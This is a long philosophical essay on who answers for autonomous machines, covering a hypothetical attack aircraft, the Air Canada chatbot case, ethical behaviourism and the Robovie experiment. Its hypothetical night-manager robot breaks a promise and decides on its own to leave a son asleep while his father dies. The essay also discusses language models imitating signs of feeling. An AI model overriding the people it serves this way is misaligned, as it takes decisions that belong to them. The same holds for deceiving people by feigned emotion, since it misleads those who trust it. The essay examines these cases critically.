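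Before the aircraft entered service, a tester ran 400 simulated surrenders. In 300 of them friendly troops were nearby, and the aircraft attacked 3 times (1 per cent). The other 100 were remote, and it attacked 12 times (12 per cent). She reported only the combined rate of 3.75 per cent (15 attacks in 400), which was below the army's limit of 5 per cent. An officer read her report and sent the aircraft to a remote region.

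| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | A high enough guarding cost would outweigh a surrender | Ruled out attacks on anyone surrendering |
| Tester | The aircraft attacked in 12 per cent of remote surrenders | Reported that figure separately |
| Officer | The region was remote, and the report gave one overall figure | Asked about remote areas, or kept the aircraft near friendly troops |

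If four groups try to surrender in the remote region, and the aircraft's decisions about them are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is 1 − 0.88⁴, or about 40 per cent. The officer, relying on the report, would have put it at 1 − 0.9625⁴, or about 14 per cent. All three people could have foreseen that a group might die, though not which one. The tester seems most to blame, because she knew how dangerous the aircraft was in remote areas and left that out of the report. The officer has a partial excuse, because the report misled him. But even 14 per cent is a high risk of a massacre, and both he and the people who set the limit at 5 per cent have to answer for accepting it.

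Sparrow could say that this aircraft is too simple, because it only weighs factors that people chose for it, whereas the machine he has in mind would form its own aims. But arming a machine whose aims might change in ways nobody could foresee would be reckless, and the people who decided to do so would be easy to identify.

### Why responsibility is not a fixed sum

Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. In a note he calls this an oversimplification, since people who helped the agent or set up the situation may share some responsibility for the outcome. But he still thinks that because the agent is the author of its actions, others can't be responsible for them. This treats responsibility somewhat like a fixed amount, so that others have less if the machine has more.

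The aircraft example shows why people's contributions to a risk cannot be treated as shares of it. Suppose that a ban on attacking surrendering soldiers would have cut the rate in remote areas to 1 per cent, leaving only cases where the aircraft failed to recognise a surrender. The chance of at least one attack in four cases would then have been 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent. Suppose too that the officer would have kept the aircraft near friendly troops if the tester had reported the remote figure, and that he could also have done so on his own initiative. Keeping it there would also have reduced the chance to 4 per cent. Each of the three could therefore have removed 36 of the 40 percentage points of risk. Those reductions add up to 108 points, which is more than the whole risk.

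Blame works in a similar way. In Nyholm's example, an adult and a child rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult, whose idea it was, supervises. The adult is responsible and the child may not be. If a second adult had held the gun, both adults would have been responsible, and the one who planned the robbery would have been no less to blame.

Another person's free choice sometimes relieves someone of responsibility. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not normally responsible if the customer murders someone with it, because she had no reason to expect the murder. If he had told her his plan, she would share the blame, however freely he acted. Similarly, even if the aircraft were a moral agent that could have refused to attack, the tester would still have known the same figure and left it out of the same report. Her responsibility would shrink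 only if the aircraft's agency made the attack harder to foresee.

Compensation differs from blame because a loss usually has a definite size. If a court orders one person to pay for all of it, the others may have nothing left to pay. Someone who argues from legal liability to moral responsibility can easily assume, wrongly, that blaming one person fully also leaves less blame for the others. Matthias says that he will mostly treat legal liability and moral responsibility together.

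### Supervision and command

Nyholm accepts that robot weapons are agents of a kind but denies that they act independently. A basic agent pursues goals in a way that responds to its surroundings. A more advanced one also follows rules, and may do so under a supervisor who can stop it. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either defend its behavior or change it. Nyholm compares a robot car or weapon to a child who rakes the leaves because a parent told her to. The child does most of the work, but the parent set the goal and is watching. But when she plays with her toys, she pursues her own goal, even if her parents are watching.

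A military robot pursues its officers' goals, and the officers can stop using it if they dislike the results. Engineers can change its software. Nyholm therefore thinks people should ask which humans are most responsible, and he sees little reason to worry that none are. A real responsibility gap might arise if a robot appeared on the battlefield out of thin air. To find the responsible humans, he suggests asking who supervises the robot, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it, and who understands roughly how it works.

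Google and Tesla have differed over who is responsible when their cars crash. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted some of the responsibility. After a man died in a Tesla on autopilot that May, Tesla said that the customer was always in control and responsible. Both promised to improve their cars, so even Tesla acted as though its engineers had some influence over what happened.

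Nyholm's account is weak because officers who stop using a weapon after a massacre were not supervising it when it chose its target. Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve every attack would solve the problem he raises for a while, but that armies will be under pressure to drop the requirement. Air combat may become too fast for people to make the decisions, and an enemy can jam the radio link to a human operator. Nyholm allows that genuine gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots, and the AI agents of July 2026 made that possibility much more plausible.

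"Collaborates" is also an odd word for what an officer does with a bomb, but Nyholm's conclusion does not depend on it. If the weapon is only an instrument, the officer is responsible for using it, as she would be for any other instrument.

The law of command responsibility covers commanders who do not control every act of their troops. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a commander can be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. She need not have ordered the crime or known which soldier would commit it. This counts against the claim that officers cannot be responsible for targets they did not choose.

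The rule does not transfer perfectly to robots, because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine that is not a moral agent may be unable to do. A court might have to charge the commander directly for using the weapon recklessly. It would also be harder to convict her for the first massacre than for the second, since after the first she would know what the weapon could do.

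An inquiry may have trouble finding the people responsible. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, describe this difficulty in healthcare, where staff, patients and learning machines act together and it is hard to see how the automated part works. They stress that a robot can act only together with the people who deploy and maintain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. However, failing to find the person responsible does not show that no one was responsible, and better records would help only if someone was.

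### Whether a gap would matter

Königs also asks why a responsibility gap would be a problem if one occurred. He considers worries about its consequences and about the rules of war, and thinks neither justifies much concern. If an army's robots killed far fewer surrendering soldiers than its human troops did, many enemy soldiers might prefer to face the robots, even if nobody could be held responsible for the rare massacre.

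Sparrow would reply that respect for enemies does not depend on the number of deaths. He accepts that war sometimes causes deaths for which nobody could justly be held responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically cause them. He later argued that robot weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants or even show disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016) answers that they are no different in this regard from widely accepted weapons. A soldier killed by long-range artillery may not have been shown much respect either.

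Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does, but think he has overlooked a possibility. A person of sufficiently high standing could freely accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, in return for social prestige. Her consent makes it less unfair to punish her, and the prospect of punishment might make her more careful about which weapons she approves. But consent does not make her guilty, just as offering to serve a thief's prison sentence does not make someone a thief. And if the families of the dead soldiers asked why the robot had dropped its bombs, she could only explain why she had let the army use it.

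Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in his 2021 article, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He argues that responsibility takes several forms, and that people can respond to harm in more ways than those who fear a gap suppose, including some directed at the machine itself. This is plausible if it means that people can investigate a robot's behaviour and correct it. But correcting a robot will not satisfy a victim's family who think somebody deserves blame, and they may be right if a human was careless.

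### A program that rewrites itself

The tester's figures describe the aircraft as it was in the laboratory. If it changed its own program in service, its designers might claim that it was no longer the machine they had built. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf consider whether a program could change itself so much that its designer would no longer be responsible for it. They hold that if a program cannot modify the table that controls it, the designer is fully responsible for what it does. If it can modify the whole table, and can learn and form intentions in an extended sense, it may meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue that even then the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility.

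*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* agrees and offers a test, which traces a machine's rules to whoever or whatever supplied them, then traces each supplier's own rules in the same way, and so on. If every line ends at a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, the machine is not a moral agent, and those humans are responsible for it. A mousetrap's rules come directly from the people who designed and set it. The aircraft's rules come partly from a learning program, whose own rules come from a programmer. A machine could qualify as a moral agent only by rewriting the part of itself that does the rewriting until nothing of the original was left. The paper considered this beyond any foreseeable technology, but that looks less certain now that language models can write software, including software for training other models.

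The paper argues, roughly, that a designer's responsibility does not shrink because her machine builds a second machine, which builds a third, and so on for a hundred generations. In its example, you switch on a sealed machine that will build something unpredictable, and it builds a weapon. You are responsible for the weapon because you chose to switch the machine on. It would be strange if you became less responsible when you opened the casing and found that a hundred machines inside had each built the next.

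The test is less convincing as a way of assigning blame. People may have supplied all of a machine's rules and still have done nothing wrong, for instance if an undetectable defect made it misfire. Tracing the rules shows whose conduct an inquiry should examine, but not whether that conduct was careless. The paper also treats adult humans as a special case, counting an adult in her right mind among the suppliers of her own rules without saying what she does that a learning machine could not.

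### The chatbot that gave the wrong advice

Some of these ideas came before a tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. The Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for what a chatbot on its website had said. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot that day about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied well within the 90 days, but did not get the reduction. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

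Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

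Moffatt still had to show negligence, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The airline could not explain why its page on bereavement travel was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, for a total of 812.02 dollars with interest and fees.

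The ruling supports the view that a company can be negligent without controlling everything its machine does. The tribunal never asked whether anyone at Air Canada could have predicted the chatbot's answer. But the ruling is weak evidence against Matthias, since the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have been a learning machine. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, warned other legal scholars that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal also decided only who should pay, and did not have to decide whether any individual at the airline deserved blame.

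Even if the chatbot had been a responsible agent, Air Canada would probably have lost. An employer is generally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, even when the employees are also responsible, so the airline would also have had to pay if a human at its call centre had carelessly given Moffatt the same advice.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, along with nonhuman animals and parts of the natural environment. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for damage they caused, but in 2020 it opposed giving AI systems legal personality. One reason for caution is that a company could shift its liabilities to a machine that owned nothing.

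These laws do not settle whether a machine could be a moral agent, because legal and moral status can differ. A company can be a legal person as soon as it is registered, before it has done anything, and a slave was a moral agent whatever the law said. Refusing personhood to a machine also does not decide which human should answer for it. In Idaho or Utah, a customer like Moffatt would still have to prove that the airline had been careless, and a court hearing a case about the robot aircraft would still have to choose between the programmer, the tester and the officer, or find against all three.

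## The robot that behaves exactly like a responsible person

Air Canada's chatbot gave a bereaved customer bad advice and played no part in the dispute that followed. A more capable machine might have answered for its mistake. Suppose a robot runs a nursing home at night and has promised a resident's son that it will phone him if his father gets worse. One night at three, the father's breathing changes. The roads are icy, so the robot decides to let the son sleep until six, and the father dies at five. The robot tells the son what it decided and why, without using the ice as an excuse, and admits that the decision was the son's to make. It phones the next time it has made such a promise and a resident gets worse.

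The staff have worked with this robot for years, and none of them can tell its conduct, explanations or apologies from those of a conscientious adult. If the son blames it, he can defend himself with an argument that starts from the problem of other minds:

1. We credit other people with moral agency on the evidence of their behaviour alone.
2. Like evidence deserves like treatment.
3. The robot's behaviour gives us the same evidence as a responsible adult's.
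4. We should therefore treat the robot as a moral agent.

The conclusion is about how to treat the robot and does not say that it has a mind.

### Three versions of the argument

Sullins uses the argument to lower the standard a robot must meet. Since nobody can prove that people have real intentions, he asks only that everyone involved seem to have a "comparable level of personal intentionality and free will". The night manager easily meets this standard. But he also says that a robot's beliefs, or the programs that stand in for them, must motivate it when it deals with moral problems, which is a condition on what happens inside it. If a supervisor played a recorded apology through the robot's speaker, the son would hear the same words, but none of the robot's beliefs would have prompted them.

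Tollon directs his version of the argument at Johnson's claim that a moral agent must have mental states, and he published it again as an article, *Do others mind?* (2021). He argues that all our evidence about why another person acted is external, so if moral agents needed inner states that others could verify, humans would not qualify either. He also holds that any acceptable theory has to count humans as moral agents. He concludes that a theory can require only that moral agents appear to have inner states.

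His own account requires less than that. He keeps Floridi and Sanders's criteria but replaces "autonomy" with "independence from human control" to avoid the older word's associations. He says a police dog that attacks an innocent person by mistake can count as a moral agent, because it caused a moral harm. The night manager would qualify too, but the standard is so low that meeting it does not put the robot on a level with a responsible adult.

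Danaher gives the most detailed version in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*. He begins with Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face that received Saudi Arabian citizenship in October 2017, which many people took for a marketing stunt. One critic said that she was putting her own smartphone in a dress and calling it Isobel. Danaher replies that a sufficiently good and consistent performance can be enough for moral status. On his view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, people should give a robot the same moral status as a human or an animal if it behaves in roughly the same way, even if it doesn't fidget, sweat or scratch its nose.

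Danaher claims that behaviour is a sufficient reason to believe in inner states, and that people have no other way of finding out about them. He does not deny that inner states exist, or even that they are what ultimately matters. He applies his claim to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that look and act like humans but have no conscious experiences. He says we should treat a zombie like anyone else because we could never have good enough evidence that it was one.

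Danaher is mainly concerned with moral patients, and with duties such as not damaging a robot or erasing its memories without a good reason. But the principle he relies on covers duties as well as rights. If certain behaviour leads us to ascribe rights and duties to a person, and a robot behaves in roughly the same way, we must either ascribe them to the robot too or reconsider our grounds for ascribing them to the person. A being with moral duties is a moral agent, so the principle should also apply to the night manager's agency, although he does not develop this point.

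### Evidence other than behaviour

The first step is false if taken literally. Before a new neighbour says a word, you know that she has a brain like yours, that she was once a child, and that whatever produced your feelings probably produced hers. Shared biology matters to several classical answers to the problem of other minds, and robots lack it. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, compares robots with crustaceans. To investigate whether a lobster is conscious, we can compare its nervous system with ours and ask what consciousness might have done for its ancestors. Neither method works for a robot, unless it contains neural tissue, because it has no neuroanatomy and did not evolve by natural selection. DeGrazia still thinks robots might become conscious, since nobody understands the mind well enough to rule it out.

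Danaher answers that evidence about brains itself depends on behaviour. Neuroscientists learn which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in scanners what they feel. That is true, but evidence can come to correct the evidence that first supported it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how warm things felt, and now a nurse believes the thermometer when a feverish patient complains of cold. Similarly, an anaesthetist may check the brain activity of a patient whose muscles are paralysed, who could be awake but unable to show it.

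Danaher also counts brain activity as behaviour, because people can observe it. This makes the first step more plausible, since a definition limited to what people say and do would leave out some of our evidence about them. But it makes the third step less plausible. If behaviour includes everything an observer could record inside the head, the robot does not behave like an adult, because what happens inside it looks quite different. Danaher could reply that these differences are irrelevant, since more than one mechanism may be able to produce a mind. That may be true, but an observer would still have one kind of evidence about the son that she lacks about the robot.

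Danaher argues that biology is not essential by imagining that doctors tell you your spouse of twenty years is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with a silicon-based body. It would be cruel to stop caring about your spouse for that reason, and he is surely right that the material alone should not matter. But suppose instead that a company had built your spouse and trained it on recordings of happy marriages to say whatever a loving partner would say. You might still treat it well, but you would have a new reason to wonder whether it had ever loved you.

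People's readiness to see minds in machines adds little evidence that the machines have them. The philosopher John Harris has discussed what might be called bilateral mind-reading, in which humans and intelligent machines try to read each other's minds. He also asked how we might persuade a superintelligent machine that we deserve moral consideration. Nyholm (2019), in *Other Minds, Other Intelligences*, replied that our tendency to attribute minds even to robots with very limited AI is a more pressing issue. If people see minds in such simple machines, the fact that they see one in the night manager does little to show that it has one. A machine that could read people well would also know which signs of a mind they look for.

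### Requirements that nobody can verify

Tollon argues that moral agency cannot require mental states because nobody can verify them, but the law of murder shows why this does not follow. In England a killer is guilty of murder only if he intended to kill or to cause serious harm. Jurors never observe that intention and have sometimes been wrong about it, but murder still requires it. Johnson can likewise say that a moral agent must have mental states, and that we have good though not conclusive evidence that other people have them. Tollon's argument works against someone who demands proof in every case, which Johnson does not need to do.

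In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2013) argues that there is a fact about whether a machine is conscious, even if nobody can ever establish it. In his example, a robot gardener shows convincing signs of distress whenever its owner mistreats it for poor weeding. On his view, a society could agree that such robots suffer when they are no more sentient than a lawnmower, or could fail to recognize real suffering. He contrasts this with social relationism, which holds that the answer depends on the attitudes a society comes to adopt, so there is no further fact for the society to get wrong. Mark Coeckelbergh, one of the relationists he discusses, has also defended judging robots by how they appear.

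Danaher appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can". He argues that if we can detect consciousness only through behaviour, then consciousness can guide our treatment of others only through behaviour. This is a sensible point about what anyone can expect of us. If the night manager feels nothing and the son cannot know this, he does not deserve criticism for treating the robot as though it had feelings. But he would still be mistaken about the robot, and the principle does not improve his evidence.

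### Imitation

Hoverflies are harmless, but many have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp because birds avoid wasps. For anyone who knows this, stripes are not good evidence that an insect can sting. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober make a similar argument about machines designed to resemble us. If a machine talks like a conscious being because its makers wanted it to, the way it talks is a poor reason to think it is conscious, though it may still be. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a related "gaming problem", which is that a language model can reproduce the signs of feeling in the human writing it learned from, whether or not it has feelings.

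Michael Hauskeller makes much the same objection in a passage that Danaher quotes. As long as we can explain a robot's behaviour by its design and programming, he says, we have no good reason to think the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher replies that people can also design animals and even babies, by selective breeding or genetic engineering, and that nobody would deny such a baby moral status. But this does not answer the objection, which is about what explains the behaviour. The best explanation for a genetically engineered baby's crying is still that something hurts, whereas training on millions of apologies can explain why a robot apologises.

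According to *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), Danaher's theory is strongest if it relies on inference to the best explanation. In that case, he cannot set aside what engineers know about how a robot came to behave as it does, because that knowledge affects which explanation is best.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 advanced robots have minds, meaning whatever inner states moral agency requires, and that 90 of those 100 behave like responsible adults. The proportion of responsibly behaving robots that have minds then depends on how many of the 900 robots without minds behave the same way.

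| Mindless robots that behave responsibly | With minds | Without minds | Chance that a responsible-seeming robot has a mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 90 | 9 | 90 ÷ 99, or about 0.91 |
| 60 per cent | 90 | 540 | 90 ÷ 630, or about 0.14 |

The robots behave equally well in both rows. In the first, good behaviour is rare without a mind, so it is strong evidence of one. In the second, training often produces good behaviour without a mind, so observing it raises the probability of a mind only from 0.1 to 0.14.

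The second step is wrong because similar evidence deserves similar treatment only when the rest of the evidence is similar too. Suppose a woman is already 99 per cent sure that her neighbour has a mind, because of what she knows about human beings. Even if she uses the figure of 60 per cent, her neighbour's good behaviour raises the probability slightly, to about 99.3 per cent. She can therefore consistently be nearly certain that her neighbour has a mind and doubtful that the robot does, even though both behave the same way.

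Years of good conduct do little to make up for this, because the conversations are not independent evidence. If the robot is a good imitator, it will probably do as well in the tenth conversation as in the first, so the later ones add little. With the figures in the second row, responsible behaviour is one and a half times as likely from a robot with a mind as from one without. If the son wrongly treated ten good conversations as independent, he would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and get a probability of about 0.86.

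Danaher thinks we detect pretence by checking whether behaviour is consistent. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg and you see him running the next day, you can conclude he was faking. This works because a person who fakes an injury has to keep up the act, and usually forgets or stops when he has what he wants. But a machine that has learned how people in pain behave may have no ordinary behaviour to return to.

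Children also learn to apologise by imitation, so a four-year-old's "sorry" is often weak evidence of remorse. But her parents can see her tears, and they know that children normally come to feel the remorse they first imitate.

Defenders of the robot can also question the figure of 60 per cent. Copying a phrase takes no understanding, but copying a conscientious person's judgement through years of unforeseen situations may require working out what such a person would consider. In that case, the training that made the imitation perfect might also have produced something like what usually causes responsible behaviour. It is hard to tell from the outside how likely this is, which is one reason researchers look for evidence inside AI models. Behaviour that the training cannot explain would also be evidence. If a robot had never come across an apology and still went back to the son to make amends,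 imitation would be a poor explanation.

### The moral Turing test

Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen and colleagues suggested a version for moral agency. According to Stahl's *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, the judges in this version talk to both parties only about morality. If they cannot identify the machine more often than by guessing, it counts as a moral agent by this criterion. The test was meant to avoid disputes about which ethical standards are correct.

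A machine can pass a test just because the test was too small to detect a real difference between it and a person. Suppose judges can pick out a machine 70 per cent of the time, and a tester asks ten of them for one verdict each. She decides that the machine fails only if at least nine are right, because guessing would produce that result only about 1 per cent of the time. The machine will then pass about 85 per cent of the time. With 100 judges and an equally strict standard of at least 62 right answers, it would pass only about 3 per cent of the time.

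Stahl also objects that people disagree so much about morality, and differ so much in their skill at arguing, that some decent people might fail the test, and that it examines what a machine says about morality rather than what it does. A hypocrite who argues well would therefore pass.

Writing in 2004, Stahl did not expect a computer to pass the test any time soon, because he thought it would have to understand the situations under discussion. For example, whether it is wrong to push an old lady off the pavement into the road depends on countless facts, such as whether you want to kill her, whether she asked you to do it, and whether a skater was about to hit her. No rule settles in advance which facts matter. Stahl thought people can tell because they share a world and learned its meanings by growing up in it. He thought a machine would probably need a body and a similar upbringing.

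Language models have now done much of what he thought unlikely, without a body or a childhood. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and the other by the language model GPT-4. Before they knew that a machine was involved, the participants rated the model's reasoning better than the person's in almost every respect, including virtue and trustworthiness. When later asked which evaluations came from a computer, they did better than chance. So GPT-4 failed the test in its original form, possibly because its answers were too good. It did well by another standard proposed by Allen and colleagues, that judges should not find the machine less moral than the human.

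Stahl conceded that a machine which passed the ordinary Turing test could probably pass the moral one too. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked to a person and a language model at the same time for five minutes. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona.

These results are a problem for Stahl's argument. Either language models understand moral situations after all, or a machine can talk convincingly about them without understanding them. If the second is true, the test is a poor criterion of moral agency, and Stahl himself said that even if a machine passed, people would still need to debate what this meant. The night manager has done much more than pass a conversation test, since it has behaved well for years. But a longer and more varied test helps only if a machine without the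 relevant inner states would be likely to fail it.

### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

Consciousness is the most disputed of the inner states that a moral agent might need. Semler (2025) notes that sceptics about artificial moral agents have given several reasons for requiring it. Some say that having intentions involves experiencing them, others that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and others that moral judgements do.

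Himma requires a moral agent to know right from wrong and to be able to choose its acts freely. For example, someone made uncontrollably angry by an injected drug has not chosen what he does. Neither condition mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks it is reasonable to suppose that both require it. His clearest argument is still the one about pride and shame.

This argument concerns how blame affects whoever is blamed, but blame can make sense without having any effect. People blame the dead, who can no longer feel ashamed. Himma can fairly answer that the dead were conscious when they acted. But this reply suggests that blame depends on the wrongdoer's state of mind at the time, not on whether he will feel the blame. Himma then needs a reason to think that an unconscious being could not have acted wrongly.

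Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines beings that behave as moral agents do but feel nothing, and argues that algorithms are functionally zombies of this kind. She says that one must know pain from experience to understand what it is to hurt someone. An algorithm that feels nothing can have values only as items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. In her view, a being that does not feel cannot value anything, and therefore cannot act for moral reasons. The night manager may have ranked the son's sleep above his wish to be with his father, but on this account neither mattered to it.

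A moral agent need not have felt the particular harm it causes. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain and still know that it is wrong to hurt others. But these people have been frightened, lonely or disappointed, so they know from experience what it is for something to be bad. Their example does not settle whether a being that had never felt anything could understand any harm at all.

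Danaher and Véliz reach opposite conclusions about zombies partly because they ask different questions. Véliz asks what follows if a being definitely feels nothing, whereas Danaher asks how to treat a being that we can judge only by its behaviour. Someone could accept both answers and say that a zombie would not be a moral agent but that we should treat it as one. But the traditional zombie is an exact physical copy of a human, so nobody could have a physical reason to doubt that it was conscious. We already have such a reason to doubt that the night manager is conscious, because it is a robot and not a physical copy of a human.

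A functionalist would reject Véliz's description of the robot. On this view, to value something is to be in a state that makes one notice threats to it, give up other goods for it and try to repair any damage to it. If the robot's concern for the son does all this, then the robot values him, whatever the state is made of, and comparing that concern to a list leaves out most of what it does. A functionalist may add that a complete functional copy of a human would be conscious, so zombies of Véliz's kind are impossible. Her supporters will reply with the old objection that functionalism leaves out how things feel.

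But functionalism does not make the original argument work, because it is a theory about internal processes as well as outward behaviour. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table of sensible conversations. It would talk as well as a person, but nothing in it would correspond to considering a question. Similarly, one robot might apologise because it has traced the harm to its own decision and changed how it decides, while another picks the words most likely to calm a complainant. The son would hear the same apology from both, but functionalists should still want to know which process produced it.

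Requiring moral agents to have some inner property can exclude people as well as robots. Sullins reports an argument by Joseph Emile Nadeau that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, which only a strictly logical theorem prover can do. Human brains do not seem to contain one, so Nadeau concluded that suitably built robots would be the first truly moral agents on earth. Few people will accept a requirement that excludes all humans. Consciousness is a more plausible requirement partly because it does not exclude them.

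### Being wrong about a patient and being wrong about an agent

Danaher says that when it is uncertain whether a being has moral status, philosophers usually recommend treating it as if it does, because excluding a being that matters is worse than including one that does not. He adds that this may favour a low standard, such as behaving like a chicken or a mouse, which robots could soon meet if they have not already.

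This reasoning does not carry over easily to moral agency. People who wrongly treat the night manager as a moral patient waste some care on a machine. If they wrongly treat it as a moral agent, the son may forgive a machine that feels no regret, and the home's owners, who let it decide when to phone relatives, may be content to let it take the blame. The owners would be no less responsible even if the robot were a moral agent, but a convincing apology from it might stop people from asking about the owners' responsibility.

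Danaher quotes two scholars of disability law, Anna Arstein-Kerslake and Eilionóir Flynn, who would presume that a disabled person acted intentionally whenever there is doubt. They think denying moral agency to people with disabilities is more dangerous than accepting that everyone has it. Their reasons are good, but they concern human beings, and we have no comparable reason to attribute human behaviour to imitation.

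If the robot really were a moral agent, the staff would be making the opposite mistake by retraining someone they ought to be arguing with. They can reduce both risks by deciding separately on each part of treating it as a moral agent, since each part needs different evidence. Residents can rely on the robot's promises if it has a good record of keeping them, whether or not it feels anything. Managers can ask for its reasons and use the answers if they turn out to be accurate. Resenting, forgiving or punishing the robot makes sense only if there is someone there to resent, and its good behaviour is much weaker evidence of that.

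### What inspection can settle

Many of the facts relevant to a robot's moral agency are ordinary ones, and some are easier to establish about a robot than about a person. So the problem of other minds does not make everything about a robot uncertain except its outward behaviour, although some people think it does.

| Question about the night manager | How to investigate it |
|---|---|
| Was anyone steering it at three that morning? | Check its network records, and see whether it behaves the same way with the connection cut |
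| Did someone write the apology in advance? | Search its program and training data |
| Did the icy roads affect its decision? | Run the decision again with dry roads |
| Does it keep promises when nobody seems to be watching? | Set up situations in which it appears to be unobserved |
| Did it feel anything when the father died? | No agreed method |

Only the last question raises the problem of other minds in its difficult form. People can hardly ever answer the third question about each other, because nobody can put a human nurse back into the same night with one fact changed. If the robot's makers have kept the right records, they may be able to rerun the robot's night this way many times. They could then learn whether it responded to the reasons it gave, which bears on its moral agency whether or not it is conscious.

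If nobody was steering the robot that night, it was operationally autonomous, but people may still have done much to shape what it could do. Tollon draws on Richard Alterman's distinction between the stage when people prepare a system and the stage when it runs. When a fault appears in a running system, its engineers return it to the preparation stage, so its abilities are the joint product of people and machine. Tollon therefore prefers to ask how far a system operates independently of humans, not whether it does. A night manager that engineers adjusted every week would be less independent than one they had left alone for years, even if neither had an operator that night.

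A hidden operator would make the most difference. If a nurse in a back room were moving the robot and speaking through it, its conduct, explanations and apologies would match a responsible adult's because they would be the nurse's own. The son would be right to think he was dealing with a moral agent, but that agent would be the nurse, not the robot.

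## The experiment in which people blamed a robot run by a hidden operator

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Peter Kahn and fellow psychologists in Seattle tested how people judge a robot run by a hidden operator. 40 undergraduates each spent about 15 minutes alone with a humanoid robot called Robovie, talking with it and playing a short game. The robot then gave each student a false score that cost them a $20 prize, and an interviewer asked how far they held the robot accountable.

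### A game nobody could win

*Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) includes the script. Robovie shook the student's hand, showed her a bonsai tree, asked her to move a ball out of its way and complimented her shoes. When the experimenter contradicted the robot about where the trees had come from, Robovie stuck to its account, and the experimenter then remembered that it was right and apologised. Anyone who watched this exchange had some reason to trust the robot's memory and to think that it formed its own opinions.

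In the game, the student picked a card listing 20 items and had two minutes to find at least seven of them nearby while Robovie kept score. The psychologists had made the game easy enough for everyone to find more than seven. When time ran out, with no experimenter in the room, Robovie announced that the student had found only five.

The script also gave Robovie replies to objections. It could say that it never made mistakes like that, or that the student had seemed nervous. If she showed it the items she had crossed off, it insisted that she must be mistaken. If she asked for the experimenter, it answered that there was no need, because "I am the one responsible." A second experimenter came in when the student accepted the result, raised her voice in anger or said nothing for ten seconds, or when the argument began to repeat itself. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting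 wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), most students argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

Someone in another room was controlling the robot's speech and movements throughout, but the student did not learn this until the end of a 50-minute interview. The interviewer first asked whether Robovie could think, was conscious and had free will, and whether the student could forgive it. The student answered similar questions about a human and a vending machine. She also rated, from 1 to 7, how responsible and how accountable each of the three would be for a harm. In this comparison, the human did the same thing as Robovie, and the vending machine failed to give change. The interviewer then mentioned that someone else had suspected a person at a computer of controlling Robovie, asked the student whether this was right, and told her that it was.

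### What the students thought of Robovie

Of the 40 students, 26 (65 per cent) held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On the whole, they thought a human would be more accountable than Robovie, and a vending machine less so. Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that half thought Robovie was conscious, while only about 30 per cent thought it had emotions. About three-quarters thought they could forgive it.

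That makes about 30 students who could forgive Robovie and 26 who held it accountable, so a few must have been willing to forgive a robot they did not hold accountable at all. Forgiving someone normally implies that they did wrong. These students may have meant only that they would get over it, and others may have used "accountable" just as loosely.

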